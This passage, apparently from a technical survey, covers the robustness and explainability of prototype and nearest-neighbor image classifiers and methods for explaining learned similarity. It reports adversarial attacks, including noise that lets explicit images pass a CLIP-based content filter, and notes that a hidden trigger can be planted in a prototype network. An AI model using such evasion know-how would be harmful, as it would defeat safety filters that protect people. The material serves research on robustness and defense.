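When the researchers gave the networks the uncompressed versions of test photographs from those species, the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes fell sharply. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the networks weren't just lowering every score by the same proportion. Accuracy fell too, as the table shows. The table also includes a second set of networks, for which the researchers compressed randomly chosen training photographs, regardless of species.

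| Encoder | Compressed in training | Accuracy, same 100 species compressed | Accuracy, nothing compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 species | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 100 species | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 100 species | 81.08% | 49.60% |
| ResNet-18 | photographs at random | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | photographs at random | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | photographs at random | 74.59% | 76.30% |

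Accuracy fell more on the affected species than it did overall, because the photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests. If accuracy was about equal on the two halves at first, it must have fallen from about 80% to between 9% and 18% on the affected half.

The first three networks had learned to use the compression as a shortcut, because it narrowed the possible species from 200 to 100. The display gave no useful sign of this, since a reader would have seen two similar bird heads and a high score.

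Random compression during training mostly solved the problem, although the scores still varied somewhat. On uncompressed photographs, these networks were at most 1.9 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNets trained without compression. But the remedy works only for variation the developer has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could cause similar trouble, though they didn't test this.

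### Birds classified with car parts

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes instead of the input in ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer. Its training normally ties each prototype to part of a bird photograph. They replaced these prototypes with the parts of car photographs that had the closest embeddings, then adjusted the network to the new set. They also tried parts of birds from species outside the dataset. The table gives the accuracy on bird photographs.

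| Encoder | Original prototypes | Parts of other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the first two encoders, car parts worked about as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder, lost more accuracy.

Some of the matches have a visible basis. One prototype linked black wings to black car doors, and others linked blue or red plumage to bodywork of the same color. The eye of a least auklet matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. A reader who saw only small patches might find these pairs reasonable.

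The network computes with embeddings, not pictures, so if a car part has nearly the same embedding as a bird part, swapping them hardly changes the computation. The experiment shows that the picture attached to a prototype is a poor guide to what the prototype responds to, because a very different picture can take its place. It doesn't show that an ordinary ProtoViT confuses birds with cars, since that model has no car prototypes.

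Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls a prototype network's training can plant a hidden trigger that changes the prediction while the explanation conceals the cause.

### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Comparing whole cases doesn't remove the problem. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel expected Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to resist altered inputs because it searches for neighbors in every layer. They reasoned that an altered image would keep neighbors of its true class in the early layers and gain neighbors of the wrong class in the later ones, and that this disagreement would lower the prediction's credibility score.

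On handwritten digits altered by three existing methods, Papernot and McDaniel's vote was right 16.8%, 54.9% and 94.4% of the time, compared with 0.7%, 27.1% and 0.7% for the unprotected network. But those methods targeted the network, not the vote. When Papernot and McDaniel targeted the neighbors, they succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than 0.3 for digits or 0.1 for house numbers. They argued that people would also find many of these images ambiguous or even read them as the wrong class.

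Later tests were much more damaging. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) presented a stronger attack on images of digits, and *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented one on digits and other images.

| Test | Images | Largest pixel change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and Wagner | digits | 0.2 | 98.83% | 17.44% |
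| Sitawarin and Wagner | digits | 0.3 | 98.83% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | digits | 0.25 | 98.89% | 5.97% |
| Li and colleagues | house numbers | 0.05 | 90.35% | 10.23% |

For comparison, the 2018 attack left accuracy at 88.91% when Sitawarin and Wagner repeated it with a maximum change of 0.2. The method had seemed robust largely because the test was weak.

These attacks change the displayed neighbors as well as the predicted label. In one example, Sitawarin and Wagner showed five neighbors from each of four layers for a picture of a 6, and all 20 were sixes. After the attack, the method predicted 5, and most of the neighbors outside the first layer were fives. Someone who can read the digit would notice the mismatch. But in Ford and Keane's study, people recognized fewer than half of the errors on an unfamiliar script. A row of neighbors with the wrong label might well persuade someone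 who doesn't know the script.

The credibility score didn't solve the problem either. Rejecting every prediction with credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15% and let through 28% of the successful alterations at 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner still found credibility a better warning sign than an ordinary network's confidence.

Their results also suggest that the encoder is the main weak point. They attacked a neighbor vote that compared the digits pixel by pixel, without an encoder. With a maximum change of 0.2 per pixel, the vote was right 85.14% of the time. Without that limit, the attack reduced accuracy to 9.89%, but the altered digits were on average about three times as far from the originals as those that reduced the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to zero. The comparison isn't exact, because neither attack is guaranteed to find the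 smallest change that works. Pixel comparison is also impractical for most photographs.

### Neighbor search on foundation models

Recent encoders trained on enormous datasets have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests a retrieval classifier that detects sexually explicit images. The classifier gives each image the label of its nearest neighbor among 1,500 stored images, which are labeled safe, explicit or in between. The researchers altered explicit images to make them pass as safe, changing each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of explicit images that the classifier labeled correctly.

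| Encoder | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| CLIP, trained for robustness | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| DINO, trained for robustness | 84.4% | 67.1% |

With ordinary CLIP, 89.0% of the altered explicit images received the label "safe". The attack used the encoder but not the stored images, so keeping those images secret gave little protection. The attack is realistic because many retrieval systems use encoders that anyone can download.

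Croce and colleagues also adjusted a plain gray image until its embedding was close to that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, although it scored as similar to the photograph under the metric. With the robust version, the result was a recognizable picture with similar content. These are examples and not a measured rate, but they show that an image can become another's neighbor without visibly resembling it.

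Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, found similar weaknesses in a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector uses DINOv2 embeddings to compare patches of a new image with patches from four pictures of faultless products. On a standard benchmark, it scored a randomly chosen defective product as more unusual than a randomly chosen faultless one 97.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 reduced this to 25.8%, meaning the detector usually ranked the faultless product as more unusual.

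A defense that left the encoder unchanged raised the figure to 76.2%, but the figure fell to 67.1% when the attack took the defense into account. On two harder benchmarks, the defended detector scored 61.8% and 59.4% even against attacks that did not take the defense into account.

### Changes to the vote and changes to the explanation

In a retrieval classifier with a plain vote and a fixed store, altering an input can change the label only by changing the neighbors, because the neighbors alone determine the label. But the neighbors can change while the label stays the same. If noise in the input replaced three neighboring finch images with three other finch images, the vote would still be unanimous, but the reader would see different evidence.

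A prototype network gives an attacker more freedom. ProtoPNet counts only a prototype's best match, so the attacker can move that match from the head to the stomach without lowering the class score.

| Change | Effect on the label | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a bird photograph | stays correct | a head prototype matches the stomach |
| Compression removed from a bird photograph | often becomes wrong | scores fall and other prototypes rank highest |
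| Car parts replace bird prototypes | accuracy falls by 1.5 to 6.7 points | bird parts match car parts |
| Noise aimed at a neighbor vote | becomes wrong | neighbors come from the wrong class |

Ordinary robustness tests count wrong labels, so they can't detect a change that affects only the explanation.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a prototype network that reads ballot marks and found that, judged by accuracy alone, it was as vulnerable as conventional models to attackers with no access to its parameters. Some researchers have hoped that the explanation would protect the label, because an attacker would have to manipulate both to avoid suspicion. The explanation could help only if someone examined it for each ballot and noticed that something was wrong.

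### Training for robustness

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered images. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it reduced the share of photographs in which their noise could move a match from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18, and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. This made the explanations more stable, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

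Adversarial training also helps neighbor voting. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on CIFAR-10, using five neighbors from one layer of an adversarially trained network. The vote was right about 51% of the time under the two earlier attacks, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and 36.7% of the time under their own stronger attack. Training designed to protect the neighbors raised the 36.7% to 43.6%. In one example, the stronger attack changed the class of four of a truck's five neighbors before this training and only one after it.

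They also found that, before any alteration, all 50 nearest neighbors belonged to one class for 86.89% of the images that resisted the attack, but for only 22.91% of the images on which it succeeded. A unanimous vote on an unaltered image is therefore a sign that the prediction is harder to overturn, which could help people judge individual predictions. But the neighbors of an altered image may unanimously support the wrong label.

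The effect of robust training on accuracy depends on the task. Croce and colleagues found that it made encoders agree better with people about which of two pictures is more like a third. For one CLIP encoder, agreement rose from 87.2% to 90.6%. When they altered the third picture, agreement fell to 0% for the original encoder and 74.3% for the robust one. They suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. But the robust CLIP encoders were less accurate at classifying unaltered images by comparing them with written class names.

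A newer method of robust training may reduce that loss. *LORE* (2025) reports better accuracy on altered images than the method behind Croce and colleagues' best detector of explicit images, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. It also made DINOv2 more robust. These tests measured classification, so the gains may not fully carry over to neighbor search.

Another approach limits how quickly embeddings can change. Suppose that changing an input by some distance never moves its embedding by more than $L$ times that distance. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance from the query's embedding to the nearest stored case with the predicted label, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the nearest case with any other label. If the nearest case decides the label, the triangle inequality guarantees that the prediction can't change as long as the change $\delta$ to the input satisfies

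$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{2L}.$$

In the worked example with five birds, the nearest finch was at distance 0.5 and the nearest sparrow at 1.5. With $L = 1$, no change smaller than 0.5 could alter the label. With $L = 100$, the guarantee would cover only changes smaller than 0.005. Replacing $d_{\text{other}}$ with the distance to the second-nearest case of any label gives a guarantee that the displayed neighbor stays the same.

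*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) combines a limit of this kind with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest prototype. It also points out that the most stable model possible is useless, because it gives every input the same output.

### PIP-Net's alignment training

According to Chen and colleagues, ProtoPNet's training draws patches toward prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. This arranges the latent space by label but doesn't require patches that share a prototype to look alike to people.

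PIP-Net's training first learns prototypes without using labels. It makes two altered versions of each image and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. According to *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (2024), which adapts the method to brain scans, designers choose the alterations so that people would consider the two versions similar. For $n$ patches, the alignment loss is

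$$L_A = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(z_i' \cdot z_i''\right),$$

where $z_i'$ and $z_i''$ list the similarities of patch $i$ to every prototype in the two versions. Each list adds up to 1.

Suppose there are two prototypes. If both versions of a patch give (0.9, 0.1), the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If one version gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9), the product is 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69. The lowest loss therefore comes from assigning both versions firmly to the same prototype.

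This loss alone would let the network assign every patch in every image to a single prototype. A second term prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of training images. Schlinge and colleagues explain that the whole network learns to classify in a later stage, with both terms still in the training objective.

The training aims to give visually different patches different prototypes, but its two loss terms do this only indirectly. The first, the alignment loss, mainly addresses one half of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, that patches which look the same to people should match for the network. *PiPViT* (2025), which uses the method on retinal scans, describes the result as insensitivity to irrelevant noise, but there is no reason to expect this for kinds of noise that the altered versions don't include. The second term addresses the other half, that patches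 which look different should not match, by spreading patches over many prototypes, but neither term checks whether two patches assigned to the same prototype look alike.

Baniecki and Biecek's substitution of car parts doesn't work on PIP-Net, because PIP-Net doesn't tie its prototypes to stored patches. But when they gave bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, the networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar kinds of input and always returned an answer. The networks should have found no matching prototypes and returned no answer. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results that PIP-Net's developers had reported.

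### Worst-case noise and ordinary inputs

A defender of case-based classifiers can reply that a bird photograph will almost never contain, by chance, the exact noise designed to move a head prototype to the stomach, so the match may still be reliable on the photographs people take. Hoffmann and colleagues largely accept this. They don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they consider the compression experiment more relevant to practice than the noise.

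Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that a limit on pixel changes may not reflect human perception or many real situations. A few of their altered digits looked like different digits to people too, such as a 4 whose top had closed to make it look like a 9. These cases support Papernot and McDaniel's point about ambiguous images, but they can't explain most of the results. Changes of 8 steps out of 255 were enough to defeat neighbor search with CLIP, and changes that small are hard to see in a photograph.

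How much the worst case matters depends on who supplies the inputs. People who upload forbidden images have a reason to deceive a filter, and they may have the same public encoder as the filter's owner. Nobody is likely to have altered a hospital's own scans to fool the classifier, so the greater risk there comes from ordinary differences in equipment and software, such as the change in image-shrinking software that made Kauffmann and colleagues' detector miss more defects. Developers can test for this sensitivity by compressing, resizing or rescanning the same cases and checking whether the neighbors change.

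## Can we show which parts of two inputs made the model call them similar?

Checking whether the neighbors change after compression or resizing can reveal what an encoder responds to, but someone has to think of the right change first. A metric-level explanation is more direct because it divides the similarity score of two inputs among their parts. Several methods can do this for a deep encoder, and some have done well in tests where the correct answer was known. However, different methods can give conflicting results, and a person still has to interpret them.

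### Contributions from pairs of features

An ordinary attribution method divides a classifier's score among the features of one input, and the result is often shown as a heatmap. A similarity score depends on two inputs, so the importance of a region in one picture depends on what is in the other. For example, a ruler in one lesion photograph can raise the similarity score only if the second photograph contains something that the encoder represents in a similar way.

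Suppose an encoder adds an input's two features to get an embedding of one number, and the similarity of two inputs is the product of their embeddings. For $x = (1, 2)$ and $x' = (3, 1)$, the embeddings are 3 and 4, so the similarity is 12. Multiplying out the sums gives one contribution for each pair of features:

$$(1 + 2)(3 + 1) = 1 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 12.$$

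| | First feature of $x'$ (3) | Second feature of $x'$ (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature of $x$ (1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second feature of $x$ (2) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Half of the similarity comes from the second feature of $x$ together with the first feature of $x'$. Two separate heatmaps would show only the totals, 4 and 8 for $x$ and 9 and 3 for $x'$. Pair contributions of 4, 0, 5 and 3 would give the same totals, so a reader can't tell from the heatmaps which features the model paired.

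*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same expansion for any linear encoder. A deep encoder is harder to explain because the effect of each feature depends on the rest of the input.

### How BiLRP works

Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older way of explaining classifiers. LRP starts from one output of a network and works backward. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings and combines the results:

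$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x').$$

Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th number in the embedding and $h$ is the embedding's length. $\mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x)$ is a list of how much each feature of $x$ contributed to that number. $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry in one list by every entry in the other, which produces a table. In the small example, $h$ is 1, the two lists are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the result is the table above. For a longer embedding, BiLRP adds one table per number, just as a dot product adds one product per number.

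The justification comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its derivatives at a reference point. Eberle and colleagues consider networks in which scaling the input scales the embedding by the same factor. For these networks, if the reference point is close to zero, the terms that involve only one input vanish and those that involve both remain. This leads to a simpler method, Hessian × Product, which multiplies two features by the second derivative of the similarity with respect to both.

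Such derivatives are noisy in deep networks, so BiLRP applies the expansion one layer at a time. It also has a setting, $\gamma$, that gives positive connections extra weight. When $\gamma$ is zero, BiLRP and Hessian × Product give the same result. The contributions add up exactly to the similarity score if the network has no biases, which are constants that neurons add regardless of the input.

The table has an entry for every pair of features, one from each input, so inputs with $d$ features each produce $d \times d$ entries. Two pictures of 128 × 128 pixels produce about 268 million. To make the table readable, Eberle and colleagues divide each picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and add up the entries for each pair of squares, which leaves 65,536 sums. They then hide the weakest pairs and draw the others as lines between the pictures, red for positive contributions and blue for negative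 ones. Adding up the entries preserves the total, but positive and negative contributions within a pair of squares can cancel out.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a typical deep encoder, so Eberle and colleagues tested explanation methods on a task where it was clear. They trained a network to count the matches between two random six-digit sequences, which it learned to do almost perfectly. The correct explanation therefore links the matching digits. BiLRP came closest to it, while Hessian × Product added some spurious negative contributions.

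*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) reports a similar test with a language model trained to count the nouns that two sentences share. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true matches, BiLRP scored 0.81, comparing the model's embeddings of individual words scored 0.67, and Hessian × Product scored 0.62. The model's counts were imperfect on new sentences, so some of BiLRP's shortfall may come from the model's errors.

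BiLRP has also led to a correct prediction about a real network. Eberle and colleagues applied it to similarities computed at different layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For photographs of faces, the similarity at the last layer before the classifier depended mostly on the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer used more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. Classifiers trained on each layer to identify 605 people confirmed this, with 62% accuracy using the earlier layer and 19% using the last one. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because the prediction could have been wrong.

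The method also found matches that a viewer would not expect, as it later did with the annotated COVID-19 X-rays. For one pair of animal pictures, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture rather than from the large animals in both. For two video frames of a soccer player taking a corner kick, part of the similarity came from the corner flag.

### Heatmaps from the last layer

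A cheaper method divides the score at the encoder's last convolutional layer, which produces a list of numbers for each of $K \times K$ places in a picture. Many encoders average these lists to get the embedding. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, use this to write the cosine similarity as a sum over places:

$$s(x, x') = \frac{1}{K^2\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x')\rVert} \sum_{p} a_p(x)^\top f(x'),$$

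where $a_p(x)$ is the list at place $p$. Each term is one place's contribution, and swapping the pictures gives the map for the other one. If the encoder takes the maximum over places instead of the average, the method credits each number to the place where the maximum occurred.

This gives one heatmap per picture, like the row and column totals in the small example, so it doesn't show which parts of one picture were matched with which parts of the other. The division is exact only for the last layer. Each place in that layer draws on a wide area of the picture, so a bright spot may not mark the exact pixels that mattered.

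Stylianou and colleagues evaluated the maps mainly through examples. In one, the encoder gave a high score to rooms in two different hotels, and the maps highlighted similar light fixtures mounted on the headboards. They also measured how the score was spread across the embedding's components. For 1,000 pairs of face photographs, each pair showing one person, the ten largest components made up less than 30% of the score on average, so earlier displays that showed only ten components would have left out most of it.

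### Heatmaps with an attribute

A heatmap may be correct but uninformative. If a picture contains only a necklace, highlighting the necklace doesn't explain why it matched a ring. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, add a word such as "golden". Their method, SANE, first hides random parts of one picture and records how the similarity changes, which gives a heatmap. It then ranks a list of attributes by three things:

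- how likely the attribute is to be present in the picture
- how well the attribute's location matches the heatmap
- how strongly the encoder responds to the attribute in general

SANE hides parts of only one picture at a time. If two garments match because both have a special button, hiding one button lowers the similarity, but hiding both may leave it high because neither garment then shows a button. In tests on clothing, the maps were usually better when the second picture stayed intact.

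Plummer and colleagues tested the attributes by replacing a picture with similar ones that lacked the chosen attribute. On animal photographs, the similarity fell by 24.1% when SANE chose the attribute and by 8.5% when it was chosen at random. But it fell by 22.0% when they used only the third ranking, which is the same for every pair of pictures. So most of the effect on these photographs came from knowing what the encoder responds to in general, and little from the particular pair.

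They also asked 59 people to guess which of two pictures the model had scored as more similar to a third. The clothing model scored how well items go together, and the animal model scored similarity. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Shown with the pictures | Clothing | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Heatmaps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 61.3% |
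| Heatmaps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 52.5% |

On the clothing dataset, people did worse with heatmaps than without them, yet everyone who saw the heatmaps called them helpful. People did better with the attributes on both datasets. These differences are uncertain, because the 59 people were divided among seven versions of the study and each person answered only ten questions.

### Integrated Jacobians

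A derivative describes an encoder's behavior only near one input, so multiplying a feature by its derivative can give the wrong total. Suppose an encoder squares a single feature. When the feature is 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, so the multiplication gives 18. The average derivative between 0 and 3 is 3, and multiplying the feature by that average gives the correct total of 9.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, apply this idea to text encoders. They choose an uninformative reference input $r$, made up of blank tokens, and average the encoder's derivatives along a straight path from $r$ to the real input. The resulting matrix $J$ is an integrated Jacobian. With a matrix for each text, the contribution of feature $i$ in one and feature $j$ in the other is

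$$A_{ij} = (x - r)_i\,(J^\top J')_{ij}\,(x' - r')_j.$$

The contributions add up exactly to the similarity score if the reference has an embedding of zero. To ensure this, Möller and colleagues shifted all the embeddings, replaced cosine similarity with a dot product and retrained the model. When both were tested with cosine similarity, the best adjusted model correlated slightly less with human similarity ratings than the best ordinary model did (0.859 compared with 0.876).

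In practice, the average is a sum over a finite number of steps. For a layer near the output of their best model, 50 steps brought the total within about 0.005 of the score. For the earliest layers, even 2,500 steps were not enough.

Möller and colleagues call the contributions provably correct because they add up to the score, but a correct total doesn't guarantee that each entry is right. In the small example, 4, 0, 5 and 3 also add up to 12. In their 2025 survey of these methods, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues conclude that none is guaranteed to be faithful and none gives the one true explanation. They recommend treating different methods as separate pieces of evidence.

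Showing only the strongest word pairs can also give a poor summary of the score, even if each link shown is accurate. In Möller and colleagues' experiments, the top 5% of word pairs made up 77% of the score on average, but this share varied enormously between sentence pairs. A reliable total required at least 78% of the word pairs.

### Conflicting tests on CLIP

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends integrated Jacobians to CLIP without retraining it. The method uses a black picture and a blank caption as references, and the contributions add up approximately to the similarity if those references have near-zero similarity to every input. It can also compare two pictures, as a retrieval classifier does, but the main tests compared pictures with captions.

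In one test, they selected an object named in the caption and checked whether the part of the picture that their method ranked most important lay inside a box that people had drawn around that object. With OpenAI's CLIP, it did 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the next-best method. They also removed the parts of the picture that each method ranked highest, and the similarity fell fastest when they used their own method's ranking.

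The box test doesn't separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model. If CLIP recognizes a tennis racket partly from the court, a faithful map should highlight the court, but the test counts this as an error. Further training raised another CLIP model's score from 63.3% to 83.2% with the same explanation method. About half of the worst results came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects usually appear together.

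Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, take an approach that needs no derivatives. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the picture and caption and records the similarity each time. It then looks for the values $e$ that best reproduce those similarities:

$$\hat{s}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij},$$

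where $M$ is the set of visible parts. The formula includes an effect for each part alone and for each pair, including pairs within the picture or within the caption. CLIP encodes pictures and captions separately, so 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions provide a million similarities after only 2,000 encodings. Even so, a picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, and for large inputs the method may have to ignore most of them.

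Baniecki and colleagues compared explanation methods in three ways. First, they joined four photographs into one picture and checked whether each method linked the objects named in the caption to the right photographs. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect and random contributions score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP produces ordinary heatmaps. The FIxLIP version shown keeps each part visible 70% of the time.

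| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The heatmaps were almost useless with four objects because they couldn't show which word went with which photograph. Moeller and colleagues' method did best on this test but poorly on the other two. One measured how well each explanation found the parts whose removal changed the similarity most, and the other how well it ranked the similarities of randomly masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the method did poorly because it leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within one input.

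The conflict with Moeller and colleagues' own removal test probably arises because they removed parts of one input and kept the other intact, while Baniecki and colleagues removed parts of both. The ranking test also favors FIxLIP, which chooses its values to reproduce the similarities of masked inputs. Even one method can give several maps for the same score. FIxLIP was more accurate for lightly masked inputs when it kept 70% of the parts visible, and for heavily masked ones when it kept 30%.

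### From a map to a reason for retrieval

Even a faithful map shows where two inputs match but not which property matched. A strong link between two skin lesions could reflect their color, their borders or how sharply the camera focused. Möller and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions they compute identify the relevant pairs "but not why" they are relevant.

Sometimes knowing which parts the model linked is enough to recognize a bad reason for a match. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest link connected the word "doll" in a caption to a part of the picture that contained the word "dollar". A corner flag is also easy to recognize as irrelevant. But a difference in stain between two hospitals would probably spread weak contributions across the whole slide, and a pathologist might see a map that covers the tissue and find nothing wrong with it.

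Explaining one match also doesn't explain why the classifier retrieved that case instead of another. Suppose a query's similarity to a malignant case is 11, with 8 from the two lesions and 3 from the two rulers. Its similarity to a benign case without a ruler is 9, all from the lesions. The malignant case is nearest only because of the rulers, since the lesions alone would have put the benign case first, 9 to 8. But the rulers supplied only about a quarter of the malignant case's score, so the map for that match mostly highlights the lesion and looks reassuring.

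To find this out, someone has to compare the two matches. Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, do something similar with a query, a similar case and a dissimilar case. For each number in the embedding, they calculate

$$w_m = \big(1 - |f_m(x) - f_m(x^{+})|\big)\,|f_m(x) - f_m(x^{-})|,$$

where $x^{+}$ is the similar case and $x^{-}$ is the dissimilar one. If the three values are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.10, the weight is 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69. If the dissimilar case also has 0.80, the weight is zero, because that number doesn't help to separate the two cases. The method then uses derivatives to turn the heavily weighted numbers into a heatmap for each picture.

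In an example with two similar pictures, their maps highlighted corresponding regions more clearly than Grad-CAM did. This makes the maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. The three-way comparison also requires someone to choose the dissimilar case. A retrieval classifier may have rejected more than a million stored cases, and Opitz and colleagues say users would want to know why a search omitted a particular document. A natural choice is the closest case with a different label, since a small change in the metric could have put it among the neighbors.

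## Can the learned metric be explained in concepts people can name?

The learned metric can be partly explained in concepts people can name. Concept-level explanations are meant to name the property that made two inputs match, which region maps do not do. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions in the latent space. People or programs then try to name these directions.

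### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first turns an embedding into a long list of activations, most of them zero. The second multiplies each activation by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_{k} u_k(x)\, v_k.$$

Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th direction, $u_k(x)$ is its activation for input $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original embedding while keeping most activations at zero. The encoder doesn't change.

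A dictionary usually has more directions than the embedding has numbers, because a network may represent more properties than it has numbers to store them in. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used 6,144 directions for CLIP embeddings of 768 numbers.

The directions come without names. The simplest way to name one is to look at the inputs that activate it most. If they all show stripes, the direction is named "stripes". Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used a language model to do this for a text-search encoder. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead compared each direction with CLIP's embeddings of words. One direction matched "smile" with a cosine similarity of 0.59, and the pictures and captions that activated it most did involve smiles. But only 140 of the 6,144 directions got names that passed their checks.

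### Removing one concept at a time

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use such a dictionary to explain a similarity score. They call every direction a concept, even if nobody has named it. Their method subtracts one concept from the first embedding and records how far the similarity drops. It then does the same with the second embedding, leaving the first intact, and adds the two drops. With $s$ as the similarity formula, the importance of concept $k$ is

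$$e_k(x, x') = \big[s(f(x), f(x')) - s(f(x) - u_k(x)v_k,\, f(x'))\big] + \big[s(f(x), f(x')) - s(f(x),\, f(x') - u_k(x')v_k)\big].$$

Suppose a dictionary has two concepts, "watermark" and "lesion", whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The embedding of photograph *a* is 2 watermark + 1 lesion, and that of photograph *b* is 2 watermark + 0.5 lesion. Their dot product is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5.

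| Concept removed | Similarity after removal from *a* | Similarity after removal from *b* | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Lesion | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The watermark accounts for eight-ninths of the total, so a reader who saw these numbers would know that the lesions contributed little to the match.

Importances can also show why one case ranked above another. Suppose the store holds a third photograph, *c*, with no watermark and an embedding of 4 lesion. Its dot product with *a* is 4, and *b*'s is 4.5, so *b* is the nearer neighbor. If only the lesion counted, *c* would be nearer, with a dot product of 4 compared with 0.5 for *b*.

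*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares two passages retrieved by a medical search engine by listing the four directions whose activations differ most. The share of the passages' cosine similarity to the query that comes from these four directions varies by query. They made up 77% and 76% for a query about kidney stones, but only 53% and 35% for one about monitoring newborns on oral retinoids. In the second case, the list still included the concepts that had outweighed the correct answer.

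### Tests on collages

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on six image encoders. For the first tests, they made collages of four CIFAR-10 photographs and trained dictionaries with ten directions, one for each CIFAR-10 class.

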